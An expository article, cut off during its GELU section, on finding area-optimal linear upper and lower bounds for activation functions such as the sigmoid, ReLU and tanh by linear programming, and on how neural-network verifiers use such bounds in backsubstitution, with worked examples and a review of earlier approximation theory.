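# Optimal linear upper bounds on nonlinear functions by linear programming, and their use in neural-network verification

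## Why verifiers replace activation functions with straight lines

A linear upper bound on a function over an interval is a straight line that never falls below the function's graph on that interval. A function has many such bounds, and linear programming can find the one that follows the graph most closely. The main use of this is in neural-network verification, which aims to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a region, not just the tested ones.

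### The verification question

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function f to this number, which is called the neuron's pre-activation. Common choices of f are the logistic sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the ReLU, max(0, z). The last layer usually has no activation function, so its pre-activations are the network's output.

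Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, state the verification question in a standard form. They ask whether a linear inequality p·y ≤ d on the output vector y holds for every input in a box, where each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. The inequality holds throughout the box exactly when the maximum of p·y − d over the box is zero or less. The robustness of an image classifier fits this form. The box contains every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most some small ε, and each wrong class has one inequality, which requires its score to stay below the score of the right class.

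Without activation functions, a network's layers would collapse into a single linear function plus a constant. A verifier could easily maximise it over a box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Activation functions make the maximisation non-convex, so the output can have many local peaks, and finding one does not establish that no other is higher. In a ReLU network, each neuron whose pre-activation can take either sign doubles the number of cases to consider. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and it can be slow even on small networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, can need several hours for a single example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

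### Two lines per neuron

Most scalable verifiers therefore do not compute the exact answer. Suppose a verifier has proven that a neuron's pre-activation lies in an interval [l, u], called the pre-activation interval, for every network input in the box. Over that interval, the verifier replaces the curve f with two straight lines, a linear upper bound ax + b that is never below f and a linear lower bound that is never above it. It then assumes only that the neuron's output lies between the two lines.

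Verifiers need the interval because, on the whole real line, the ReLU has no linear upper bound and no sloped line stays above the sigmoid, since any sloped line eventually drops below zero on one side. Over a bounded interval, both functions have good linear upper bounds, and the narrower the interval, the closer the line can be to the function.

Straight lines are convenient here because a weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear. A verifier can push linear bounds through layer after layer without their form growing more complicated, and at the end it can maximise the result over a box by checking the signs of the coefficients. It treats neurons one at a time because, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out, computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

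A line is sound if it is a valid bound at every point of the interval, not just at the points that were checked. If all the lines are sound and the bound computed from them satisfies the property, this proves that the network does too. The network can also satisfy the property when the computed bound does not, because the lines admit combinations of neuron values that the real network never produces, and the property may fail only on those. When the bound does not satisfy the property, the verifier therefore returns "unknown", even though the network may well satisfy it (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*). Verifiers of this kind are called incomplete, while a complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

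An incomplete verifier can fail to prove robustness for many images that are robust. Salman and colleagues tested a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained with a method meant to make it resist attacks, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit failed to prove robustness for 34.37% of the test images. A fast verifier that bounds each activation function with one line above and one below failed for 71.34%. At least 36.97% of the images were therefore robust, but the fast verifier could not prove it.

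Complete verifiers also use incomplete bounds. Branch-and-bound verifiers split a neuron's interval in two, compute new lines that fit each part better, and keep splitting until they have a proof for every part or run out of time. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tries linear bounds first and starts splitting only if they fail. The system is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's international competition in 2023 and 2024.

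### Backsubstitution

Backsubstitution combines all these lines into one bound on the output. It works backwards through the layers, replacing each neuron with its linear bounds until only the network's inputs remain. Kern and colleagues describe the procedure in detail, and in outline it works as follows.

1. Start with p·y − d, the quantity to bound from above. The output y consists of the last layer's pre-activations, so this expression is already linear in pre-activations, and it is exact.
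2. Go back through the weights. If the current expression is q·z + r, and z = Wh + v, where h holds the previous layer's outputs, W the weights and v the biases, then the expression equals (qW)·h + (q·v + r). This step loses nothing.
3. Go back through the activation function. Each neuron's output hⱼ = f(zⱼ) now carries a coefficient. Where the coefficient is positive, put the neuron's upper line in place of hⱼ. Where it is negative, put in the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one. The expression 2h₁ − 3h₂, for instance, needs the upper line of the first neuron and the lower line of the second.
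4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the expression contains only the network's inputs.
5. Take the largest value of that expression over the box, by setting each input to its upper or lower end according to the sign of its coefficient.

At every stage, the current expression is at least as large as p·y − d for every input in the box, because steps 1 and 2 keep its value unchanged and step 3 can only raise it. The property therefore holds if the final number is zero or less, but a positive number is inconclusive.

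Step 3 needs a pre-activation interval for every neuron, which the same procedure supplies. For the first layer, the intervals come directly from the box. For each later layer, the verifier treats every neuron's pre-activation as the output of a shorter network and runs backsubstitution twice, once for an upper limit and once for a lower one, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Errors also compound, because a loose line early in the network widens the intervals in later layers, and wider intervals require looser lines.

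### A worked example

Suppose a single neuron has pre-activation z in [−2, 4] and the network's output is y = s(z) − 0.2z, where s is the logistic sigmoid. Such an expression can occur in a network with a skip connection, which carries a neuron's input past its activation function. The verifier must prove that y ≤ 0.6.

The crudest approach bounds the two terms separately. The sigmoid is increasing, so s(z) ≤ s(4) ≈ 0.982, while −0.2z is at most 0.4. The sum is about 1.38, far above 0.6, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because the terms depend on the same z but reach their maxima at different values, z = 4 and z = −2. Verifiers that carry only an interval from layer to layer lose such dependencies at every step, which is why, as Le and colleagues note, their bounds often become useless on deep networks.

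Now take as given the line 0.1966z + 0.5345, which is, up to rounding, the tangent to the sigmoid at the middle of the interval; a later section explains why that is a good choice. Because s(z) enters y with a positive coefficient, step 3 calls for an upper line, and

y ≤ (0.1966z + 0.5345) − 0.2z = −0.0034z + 0.5345.

The two z terms nearly cancel, leaving a negative coefficient. The maximum over the interval is therefore about 0.541, at z = −2, so the property holds.

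This is a proof only if the line is sound, which we can check exactly for the sigmoid. The vertical distance from the curve up to the line can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line. The sigmoid's derivative is s(1 − s), where s is its value, and Kern and colleagues solve s(1 − s) = m to get s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m). For m = 0.1966, this gives z ≈ 1 and z ≈ −1. The line is above the curve by about 0.00004 at z = 1, 0.069 at z = −1, 0.022 at the left end and 0.339 at the right end, so it is above the curve everywhere on [−2, 4].

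The same formula with m = 0.2 locates the true maximum of y, which is about 0.531 at z ≈ 0.96, so the bound of 0.541 is about 0.01 too high. This line could not prove the property y ≤ 0.535, which is also true, but a line with a slightly different slope could.

### Two linear programs

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for real unknowns to maximise or minimise a linear expression in them, subject to linear equations and inequalities. An example is to maximise 3m + 2n subject to m + n ≤ 4, m ≤ 3, m ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0. The permitted pairs (m, n) fill a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the maximum is 11, at (3, 1). When the permitted region is bounded, as here, some corner always attains the best value. Standard software solves linear programs with very many unknowns, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the program. The program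 has to be linear only in the unknowns, so its fixed coefficients and constants can come from any formula, including a nonlinear one.

Two quite different linear programs occur in verification, and the literature sometimes calls both of them simply "the LP".

The small linear program, the subject here, finds an upper-bounding line for one activation function f on one interval [l, u]. Its unknowns are the slope a and the intercept b. Each point x in the interval contributes the constraint ax + b ≥ f(x), which is linear in a and b even when f is curved, because f(x) is a constant once x is fixed. Since the interval contains infinitely many points, there are infinitely many constraints. In *LinSyn*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) keep only the constraints at a sample of points, use a linear-programming solver to find a candidate line, and then check and correct the line for the points in between.

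The large program takes the lines as given and bounds the whole network. Its unknowns are the inputs and every neuron's value before and after activation. Its constraints are the equations of each layer, the lines above and below each activation function, and the pre-activation intervals. Its objective is the output expression to be bounded. In the worked example, where h is the neuron's output, the program maximises h − 0.2z subject to −2 ≤ z ≤ 4, h ≤ 0.1966z + 0.5345, and a lower line that doesn't affect the answer. The maximum is 0.541, at z = −2 and h = 0.1413, which matches the result from backsubstitution.

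The agreement in this example holds more generally. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved that CROWN, a widely used form of backsubstitution, gives exactly the optimum of the large program if each activation function has exactly one line above it and one below, both methods use the same lines, and each neuron keeps the same pair of lines whichever later neuron the verifier is bounding. Step 3 then loses nothing, because each neuron's output has one upper bound and one lower bound once its pre-activation is fixed, and the sign of the coefficient determines which of them is the worst case. The large program also contains the interval constraints, but these add nothing if the intervals came from the same lines. Intervals that came from other lines may hold extra information that the large program uses and backsubstitution ignores. Lyu and colleagues observed different answers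 when the third condition failed.

The theorem matters because solving the large linear program takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues solved it to optimality on ReLU networks, keeping both the line at zero and the line of slope one beneath each ReLU, and computed each pre-activation interval with its own linear programs. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time. Lyu and colleagues, who also gave the solver extra lines, needed about 1,300 seconds per image in one setting on a network of 20 layers with 20 neurons each. On some networks with only 100 neurons, they had no result for a single image after 100 minutes. The reason to do this much computation is that extra lines can give a better bound. With only one line on each side, backsubstitution gives the same bound as a solver with a fraction of the computation.

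The precision of such a verifier's result depends on the lines it starts from. For years, specialists derived and proved those lines by hand. Biktairov and Deshmukh note in *SOL* (2023) that this work had covered only a handful of the most popular activation functions.

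## What makes a linear upper bound optimal

In the worked example, the tangent to the sigmoid at z = 1 proved the property. The constant line at 0.982 is also sound, but it would not have proved it. To choose a line automatically, a verifier needs a number that measures how closely a line follows the function.

Paulsen and Wang note that, ideally, that number would be the width of the resulting bounds on the network's output. But this width depends on every neuron at once, which makes it impractical to compute, so most tools evaluate each neuron's line separately. They usually measure the gap area, which is the area between the line and the function over [l, u]. Biktairov and Deshmukh justify this measure with earlier work, which found that smaller gap areas tend to go with better certification results.

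### Only the height at the midpoint matters

For a sound line g(x) = ax + b, the gap area is the integral of ax + b − f(x) from l to u. The line's own share of this integral is

∫(ax + b) dx = a(u² − l²)/2 + b(u − l) = (u − l)(ac + b) = (u − l)·g(c),

where c = (l + u)/2 is the midpoint. The gap area is therefore

(u − l)·g(c) − ∫f(x) dx.

The second term is the same for every line, so a sound line has the least gap area when it is as low as possible at the midpoint. The slope has no separate effect, because tilting a line about its midpoint adds as much area on one side as it removes on the other.

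The integral of the sigmoid over [−2, 4] is about 3.891. The constant line has height 0.982 at the midpoint, z = 1, so its gap area is 6 × 0.982 − 3.891 ≈ 2.00. The tangent at z = 1 has height 0.7311 at that point, so its gap area is about 0.495.

Papers describe the goal in slightly different ways, but the identity shows that the differences don't change which lines are optimal. Paulsen and Wang minimise the area under the upper line, which for sound lines differs from the gap area only by the integral of f. As one would expect, they got almost identical results when they minimised the area between the line and the function instead. Kern and colleagues describe most methods as minimising the area between the upper and lower lines. That area is u − l times the difference between the two lines' heights at c, so each line can be chosen independently.

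Some activation functions, such as the products inside LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), take several inputs. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove the identity for these too, over any bounded convex region, with the region's volume in place of u − l and its centre of mass in place of the midpoint.

### A linear program with infinitely many constraints

The bounding problem now has a compact form:

minimise ac + b over all a and b,
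subject to ax + b ≥ f(x) for every x in [l, u].

This is the small linear program from the previous section, now with an explicit objective. It is called a semi-infinite linear program because it has finitely many unknowns but its constraints must hold at every point in a region. Hettich and Kortanek (1993), in *Semi-infinite programming*, survey the wider class, which also includes nonlinear problems. Applications include the control of robots, mechanical stress in materials and the design of statistical experiments.

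Standard linear-programming software accepts only finitely many constraints, so it cannot solve this problem directly. But the optimal value has a simple geometric description for any continuous f.

### The envelope criterion

The concave envelope F of f on [l, u] is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below f on that interval. A string stretched tightly over the graph of f from one end to the other would trace F. F equals f where f is concave and no straight segment of F passes above it. Elsewhere, F bridges the dips in f with straight segments.

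The sigmoid on [−2, 2] is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. Its concave envelope is a straight segment from the left end to x ≈ 0.917, where the segment is tangent to the curve, and follows the curve from there on. At x = 0 the envelope has height 0.527, while the curve has height 0.5.

Biktairov and Deshmukh proved that a sound line g is optimal exactly when it meets the envelope F at the midpoint c (g(c) = F(c)).

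1. A line is sound for f exactly when it is nowhere below F. A line that is nowhere below F is nowhere below f, because F is nowhere below f. Conversely, a straight line counts as a concave function. If it is nowhere below f, it cannot be below F anywhere, because F is the smallest concave function with that property.
2. Every sound line therefore has g(c) ≥ F(c).
3. Some sound line has g(c) = F(c). The midpoint is inside the interval, and at any interior point of a concave function's graph there is a line that passes through the point and is nowhere below the function. Where F is smooth, this line is the tangent.

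The lowest possible height at the midpoint is thus F(c), and the sound lines that reach it are exactly the optimal ones.

The criterion determines which line is optimal in the worked example. On [−2, 4], the sigmoid's envelope again starts with a straight segment from x = −2 to x = 0.917. The midpoint, 1, is to the right of this segment, where the envelope and the curve coincide, so the tangent at 1 is optimal. On [−2, 2], the midpoint is 0, and the tangent there is not sound because its height at x = −2 is 0, below the sigmoid's value of 0.119. The optimal line is instead the extension of the envelope's straight segment across the interval, approximately y = 0.2041x + 0.5273.

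### Proving optimality with two points

We can confirm that a sound line is optimal from a few values of f, without computing the whole envelope.

Take some points x₁, …, x_k in the interval and give them weights w₁, …, w_k that are zero or positive, add up to 1, and make the weighted mean of the points equal to c. For any sound line g,

Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ) = g(c).

The inequality holds because g is sound, and the equality holds because g is a straight line. So each such weighted average is a lower bound on the midpoint height of every sound line. Finding the largest of these averages is the dual of the bounding problem. Every linear program has a dual, and any feasible solution to one bounds the objective value of every feasible solution to the other.

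For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the points −2 and 0.917, with weights 0.314 and 0.686, have a weighted mean of 0, the midpoint of the interval. The weighted average of the sigmoid's values at these points is 0.527. Any sound line lies on or above the sigmoid at both points, so its height at the midpoint is at least 0.527. The line 0.2041x + 0.5273 has this height, so no sound line can be lower there.

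Two points are always enough when f is continuous. Suppose a sound line touches f only to the right of the midpoint. Pick a pivot between the midpoint and the nearest point of contact, and turn the line slightly about it, lowering the line on the left and raising it on the right. The original line was above f by at least some positive amount everywhere to the left of the pivot, so a small enough turn keeps the line sound. The turn also lowers the line at the midpoint, so the original line was not optimal. The mirrored argument rules out a line that touches f only to the left, and we can lower a line that doesn't touch f at all.

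An optimal line must therefore touch f at the midpoint c or at least once on each side of it. If it touches f at c, putting weight 1 on c gives an average equal to g(c). Otherwise, one contact point from each side gives the same average, with weights chosen so that the points' weighted mean is c. So the largest average in the dual problem always equals the lowest height in the original problem.

A sound line is optimal exactly when it touches the function at the midpoint or on both sides of the midpoint. With d inputs instead of one, the dual needs at most d + 1 points.

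### From two unknowns to one

Once the slope is chosen, the best intercept follows. A line with slope m is sound when its intercept is at least f(x) − mx for every x in the interval, so the smallest sound intercept is

b(m) = max of f(x) − mx over x in [l, u].

Kern and colleagues build their verifier on this formula because it gives a sound linear bound for any slope, so a search can change the slope freely.

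With b eliminated, the height of the line at the midpoint depends on m alone:

H(m) = mc + b(m) = max of f(x) − m(x − c) over x in [l, u].

For each fixed x, f(x) − m(x − c) is linear in m. H is the maximum of these linear functions over x, so it is convex even when f is not. Any local minimum of H is therefore a global minimum, so a search that finds one has found the best slope.

The table follows H for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], where the midpoint is 0.

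| Slope m | Where the line touches the sigmoid | Height at the midpoint, H(m) | Gap area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 1.523 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.681 | 0.723 |
| 0.15 | 1.491 | 0.593 | 0.370 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.531 | 0.124 |
| 0.2041 | −2 and 0.917 | 0.527 | 0.109 |
| 0.22 | −2 | 0.559 | 0.237 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.619 | 0.477 |

If the line touches f only to the right of the midpoint, a larger slope gives a better bound, and if it touches only to the left, a smaller slope does. At the best slope, the line touches f at the midpoint or on both sides of it. A program could therefore find this slope by bisection, halving the range of candidates at each step.

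The maximum that defines b(m) still encodes the infinitely many constraints, so a verifier must either compute it exactly or overestimate it. Any underestimate, however small, gives an unsound line.

### When several lines are equally good

More than one line may attain the least gap area. For example, take lower bounds for the ReLU, max(0, x), on [−1, 1]. Every line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU and has height 0 at the midpoint, so all these lines have the same gap area, 1/2. The gap is a triangle to the right of zero when α = 0, a triangle to the left when α = 1, and two triangles of area 1/4 each when α = 1/2.

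Ties like this are rare. For upper bounds, if the envelope is above the function at the midpoint, every optimal line must pass through the same two contact points, one on each side, so there is only one such line. If the envelope meets the function at the midpoint and f has a derivative there, an optimal line touches the curve at that point without crossing it, so it must be the tangent. A tie is therefore possible only if f has a corner exactly at the midpoint. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, GELU and Swish have no corners, so their optimal upper bounds are unique.

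The ReLU has a tie only when the interval is symmetric about zero, but nearby intervals have near-ties. On [−1, 1.01] the midpoint is slightly positive, and the only optimal lower line is x, with a gap area of 0.500, compared with 0.510 for the zero line. On [−1.01, 1] the zero line is optimal instead. Paulsen and Wang quote the rule that earlier verifiers used, which takes the zero line if −l ≥ u and the line x otherwise. An arbitrarily small change in the interval can thus switch the slope from 0 to 1 while barely changing the gap area. The effect on the rest of the network may be much larger, because the two lines represent the dependence of the neuron's output on its input quite differently.

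### Other measures choose other lines

Gap area is one of several reasonable measures. Another is the largest vertical gap between the line and the function on the interval.

The function e^x is convex, so each of its tangents is a sound lower bound on [0, 1]. The tangent at the midpoint, 0.5, minimises the area of the gap between the function and the line. Minimising the largest gap gives a different tangent. For a tangent at t, the largest gap is at one of the ends of the interval, and it is smallest when the gaps at the two ends are equal. That happens when e^t = e − 1, so t = ln(e − 1) ≈ 0.541.

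| Lower line for e^x on [0, 1] | Slope | Gap area | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.0696 | 0.245 |
| Tangent at 0.541 | 1.718 | 0.0710 | 0.212 |

Accepting about 2% more area reduces the largest gap by about 14%.

For a given slope m, the tightest upper and lower lines have the same largest gap, equal to the maximum of f(x) − mx minus its minimum. A slope that minimises the largest gap for one line therefore does so for the other, and the two lines can be parallel. Minimising the area does not link the slopes in this way. For e^x on [0, 1], minimising the largest gap gives two lines of slope e − 1, the upper one being the chord between the ends of the curve. Minimising the area gives the same upper line but a flatter lower line.

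The gap area can also be weighted so that gaps count more where the pre-activation is expected to be. If w(x) is a positive weight, the integral of (ax + b)w(x) equals the total weight times the height of the line at the weighted mean of x. The arguments above therefore still apply, with the weighted mean in place of the midpoint. For the sigmoid on [−2, 4], a weight with mean 2 makes the tangent at 2 optimal, although its ordinary gap area is 0.764, compared with the minimum of 0.495. Every sound line that touches the envelope somewhere inside the interval is optimal for some weight. The ordinary gap area weights every point equally, which is a natural choice when only the interval of the pre-activation is known.

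In the worked example, a line with slightly more than the minimum gap area gives a tighter bound on y than the area-optimal line. On [−2, 4], the tightest line of slope 0.2 has a gap area about 0.0004 larger than the optimum, but it gives y ≤ 0.531, which is the true maximum up to rounding. The area-optimal line gives y ≤ 0.541. Experiments are needed to find out how often this matters in whole networks, and a later section covers them.

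### What mathematicians had already settled

Approximation theorists studied this problem, which they call best one-sided L¹ approximation, long before anyone verified neural networks. "One-sided" means that the approximating function must stay on one side of f, and "L¹" means that the error is measured by area. In *On polynomials of best one sided approximation*, DeVore and Bojanic (1966) treated polynomials, which include straight lines as the degree-one case. In *Uniqueness in best one-sided L1-approximation by algebraic polynomials on unbounded intervals*, Lenze (1989) credits them with a uniqueness theorem for bounded closed intervals and extends it to unbounded ones.

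Soon afterwards, Lewis (1970), in *Computation of best one-sided L1 approximation*, gave a procedure based on linear programming and proved that its approximations converge to the best one. Convergence is not enough for a verifier, which must stop after finitely many steps with a line that is sound.

Pinkus (1976), in *One-Sided L1 Approximation by Splines with Fixed Knots*, later proved that a continuously differentiable function has exactly one best one-sided spline (a function assembled from polynomial pieces), while a function that is merely continuous can have many. His proof counts the points where the spline touches f, with each end of the interval counting as half a point, and shows that a best spline needs at least a certain total. The theorem covers only splines of quadratic or higher degree, so it doesn't apply to straight lines. For a line, the same count would require a total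 of one, either a contact inside the interval or a contact at both ends. The two-sided test above is stricter because it also specifies where the contacts must be.

The ReLU tie is an instance of a general result. In *One-Sided L1-Approximation*, Pinkus and Totik (1986) proved that if a family of functions has at least two free coefficients, is closed under addition and scaling, and contains a function that is positive throughout the inside of the interval, then some continuous f has more than one best approximation from the family. Straight lines form such a family, with the constant 1 as the positive function, so no refinement of the method could make the best line unique for every continuous function.

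Pinkus and Totik also describe a shorter argument that earlier authors had used. It requires a formula that recovers the integral of every function in the family from its values at fewer points than there are free coefficients. For straight lines, the midpoint identity is such a formula, with one point and two coefficients. The next step is to take a line that is zero at the midpoint c, such as x − c, and replace its negative part with zero. This gives max(0, x − c), which is the ReLU with its corner moved to c. Any line that is nowhere above this function has height at most 0 at c, so its integral is at most 0. Every line α(x − c) with α from 0 to 1 reaches that limit.

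Semi-infinite programming supplied a more general theory. Hettich and Kortanek's 1993 survey covers optimality conditions, a duality theory that draws on finite linear programming, and two main families of numerical methods. Discretisation enforces the constraints at only finitely many points, as Paulsen and Wang later did for activation functions. Near a solution, local reduction replaces the full set of constraints with an equivalent finite set.

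Envelopes have a separate history in global optimisation, the search for the highest or lowest value of a function with many local peaks. Each value of F is a weighted average of values of f, so the two functions have the same maximum, and any local peak of F is that maximum. But F is hard to compute. In the 1970s, Garth McCormick gave rules for building convex and concave bounds on complicated functions from bounds on their parts. These rules avoid computing the exact envelope but can give looser bounds.

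Biktairov and Deshmukh wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had analysed the optimality of linear bounds for general scalar functions. They cite none of the work on one-sided approximation. For functions of one variable, their problem is the degree-one case of the one-sided approximation problem from the 1960s, and solving it by linear programming dates back at least to Lewis. Their paper brings to verification both a criterion that works for any number of inputs and an algorithm that returns a sound line within a chosen distance of the optimum.

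## Functions whose best line can be found exactly

By the envelope criterion, a sound upper line is optimal when it meets the concave envelope F at the midpoint c. Most common activation functions change curvature at only one or two points, so we can work out F and the best line by hand, without solving a linear program.

### Concave and convex functions

A concave function is its own envelope, so the best upper line meets f at the midpoint c. If f is differentiable at c, that line is the tangent there. The envelope of a convex function is its chord, the straight line between the two ends of its graph, so the chord is the best upper line. The best lower line is the chord for a concave function and the tangent at c for a convex one.

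Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), is a smooth approximation of the ReLU and is convex. On [−2, 4] its best upper line is the chord, about 0.6485x + 1.4242, and its best lower line is the tangent at 1, about 0.7311x + 0.5821. ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and α(e^x − 1) for negative ones, is convex only if α ≤ 1. With a larger α, its slope drops from α to 1 at zero, so it is neither convex nor concave on any interval around zero.

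Both rules extend to functions of several inputs. Biktairov and Deshmukh show that the best upper bound on a differentiable concave function is the tangent plane at the region's centre of mass. For a convex function on a box, the bound only needs to hold at the corners, so the infinitely many constraints reduce to one per corner and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so this is practical only when d is fairly small.

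### The ReLU

When l < 0 < u, the ReLU is convex but not straight, and its best upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(x − l)/(u − l). On any other interval the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation.

The best lower line is the tangent at c, which is the line x if c is positive and the zero line if c is negative. This is why the lower line switches from the zero line to the line x when u exceeds −l.

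Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, reached the same rule by comparing areas. Their verifier, DeepPoly, keeps whichever of the two lower lines encloses less area with the chord. The chord has height u/2 at c, so the midpoint identity gives their two area formulas, u(u − l)/2 for the zero line and −l(u − l)/2 for the line x. On [−1, 3] these areas are 6 and 2.

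Keeping both lower lines would confine the neuron to a triangle of area 1.5 on the same interval. DeepPoly allows only one because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers. The line x also allows outputs as low as −1, although a ReLU is never negative, and its area does not measure this drawback.

Some recent verifiers do not switch between lower lines. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks neural networks that certify that a control system stays within a safe region. Its ReLU rule uses the zero line whenever l < 0 < u, which on [−1, 3] encloses three times as much area as the line y = x would.

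### S-shaped functions

The sigmoid, tanh and arctan are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On an interval to one side of zero, the chord and tangent rules apply unchanged. If l < 0 < u and the interval is long enough, the envelope has the same shape as for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], with a straight segment that becomes tangent to the curve at some point t > 0. The tangent at t must pass through the left end of the graph, so

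f′(t)(t − l) = f(t) − f(l).

The left side is how far the tangent rises between l and t, and the right side is how far the curve rises.

This equation has no closed-form solution for the sigmoid, but bisection solves it quickly. Let

D(x) = f′(x)(x − l) − (f(x) − f(l)),

which is zero at t. The derivative of D is f″(x)(x − l), which is positive to the left of zero, where f is convex, and negative to the right. D therefore starts at 0 when x = l, rises until x = 0 and falls from then on, so it can return to zero only once.

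For the sigmoid with l = −2 and u = 4, D is positive at 0 and negative at 4, so t lies between them. D is −0.342 at 2, −0.022 at 1, and 0.084 at 0.5, so after these three steps t is between 0.5 and 1. After twenty steps, the range is less than 0.000004 wide, around t ≈ 0.917.

D(x) is also the distance by which the tangent at x passes below the curve at the left end, l. This distance is positive for x between 0 and t, so the tangent there is unsound. For x from t to u, the tangent is at or above the curve at l and over the whole concave part, which starts at 0. The curve is convex between l and 0, so a line at or above it at both ends of that interval is also at or above it in between. Every tangent at a point in [t, u] is therefore sound. A program that stops the bisection early can use the right end of its final range and still have a sound line, with only a very slightly larger area.

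The best upper line now depends on where the midpoint is.

- If c ≥ t, the envelope and the curve coincide at c, and the best line is the tangent at c.
- If c < t, the midpoint is under the straight segment, and the best line is that segment extended across the interval. This is the tangent at t, which passes through the left end of the graph.

On [−2, 4] this gives the tangent at 1 from the worked example, which has height 0.7311 at 1. On [−2, 3] the midpoint is 0.5, so the best line is the line from the left end, 0.2041x + 0.5273, the same as on [−2, 2]. Its height at the midpoint is now 0.629, and its gap area is 0.225.

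A short interval may contain no tangent point. On [−2, 0.5], for example, D is still positive at the right end u, so no segment from the left end to a later point in the interval is tangent to the curve there. The envelope is then the chord, and the best upper line is about 0.2013x + 0.5219. A program can detect this case by checking the sign of D(u) before starting the bisection.

With l fixed at −2, the best line is the chord until u reaches about 0.917, and the chord changes with u. From there to u ≈ 3.833, the best line is the tangent from the left end, which stays the same because t depends only on l. Beyond 3.833, the midpoint is to the right of t, and the best line is the tangent at the midpoint.

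The best lower lines follow from the best upper lines by symmetry, because a half turn about the point (0, 1/2) maps the sigmoid's graph onto itself. For example, the best lower line on [−2, 4] is the half turn of the best upper line on [−4, 2]. For l = −4 the tangent point is about 1.54, which is to the right of that interval's midpoint of −1. The lower line on [−2, 4] therefore passes through the right end of the graph and touches the curve at about −1.54. It is about 0.1454x + 0.4004.

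The best line for tanh follows from the one for the sigmoid s, because tanh(x) = 2s(2x) − 1. If g is the best line for the sigmoid on [2l, 2u], then 2g(2x) − 1 is the best line for tanh on [l, u]. The steps used for the sigmoid also work for arctan, with arctan's derivative in place of the sigmoid's.

### Earlier hand-made lines

Verifiers used linear bounds on S-shaped functions before anyone stated a general criterion for when such bounds are optimal. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), the paper that introduced CROWN, gave bounds for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan. DeepPoly followed in 2019 with its own rules for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

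In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022), Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit the minimum-area approach for these functions to VeriNet, a verifier that Henriksen and Lomuscio presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020). They also credit VeriNet with the proof that the midpoint tangent, when sound, has the least area. The minimum-area line they quote for [−2, 2], 0.204x + 0.527, agrees with the line from the left end derived above.

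Other rules give up some area for simplicity or for a different aim. The table compares four upper lines for the sigmoid.

| Upper line | Gap area on [−2, 3] | Gap area on [−2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal line | 0.225 | 0.495 |
| Tangent through the left end of the graph | 0.225 | 0.497 |
| Tangent parallel to the chord | 0.341 | 0.584 |
| Tangent at the right end | 1.277 | 1.683 |

Always using the tangent through the left end is harmless on these intervals, but the loss grows with u. On [−2, 8], that line has height 1.14 at the midpoint, above the sigmoid's upper limit of 1, while the midpoint tangent has height 0.953. For intervals that contain zero, Vertovec and colleagues use the tangent parallel to the chord, which makes the upper and lower lines parallel. In one example, Zhang and colleagues use tangents at the two ends. These lines are much looser than the minimum-area lines but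 give a better result for the network, and a later section considers why.

The choice of tangent point affects the gap area even where the function curves in only one direction. For the sigmoid to the right of zero, Vertovec and colleagues use the tangent at the left end of the interval. On [0, 4] this tangent is 0.25x + 0.5, and its gap area is 0.675, compared with 0.198 for the midpoint tangent. In the same appendix, they use the midpoint tangent for tanh on such intervals, which is optimal.

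Hand-derived rules can also be wrong. For tanh on an interval that contains zero, the appendix gives the tangent at the right end as the upper line. The argument about D showed that this line is sound only if u ≥ t. On [−5, 0.1], the line is about −4.95 at the left end, where tanh is about −1, so the formula as printed does not give an upper bound.

### GELU and the growing number of cases

GELU is the function xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. It is close to zero for very negative inputs, dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75, and approaches x for large inputs. Its second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density, so GELU is convex for |x| ≤ √2 and concave on either side of that range.

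If a function's curvature changes sign twice, the curve has three regions, and the ends of an interval can fall into them in six combinations. Some combinations split into further cases. On [−3, −0.5], for example, the chord is below the curve at −2.5 and above it at −1, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

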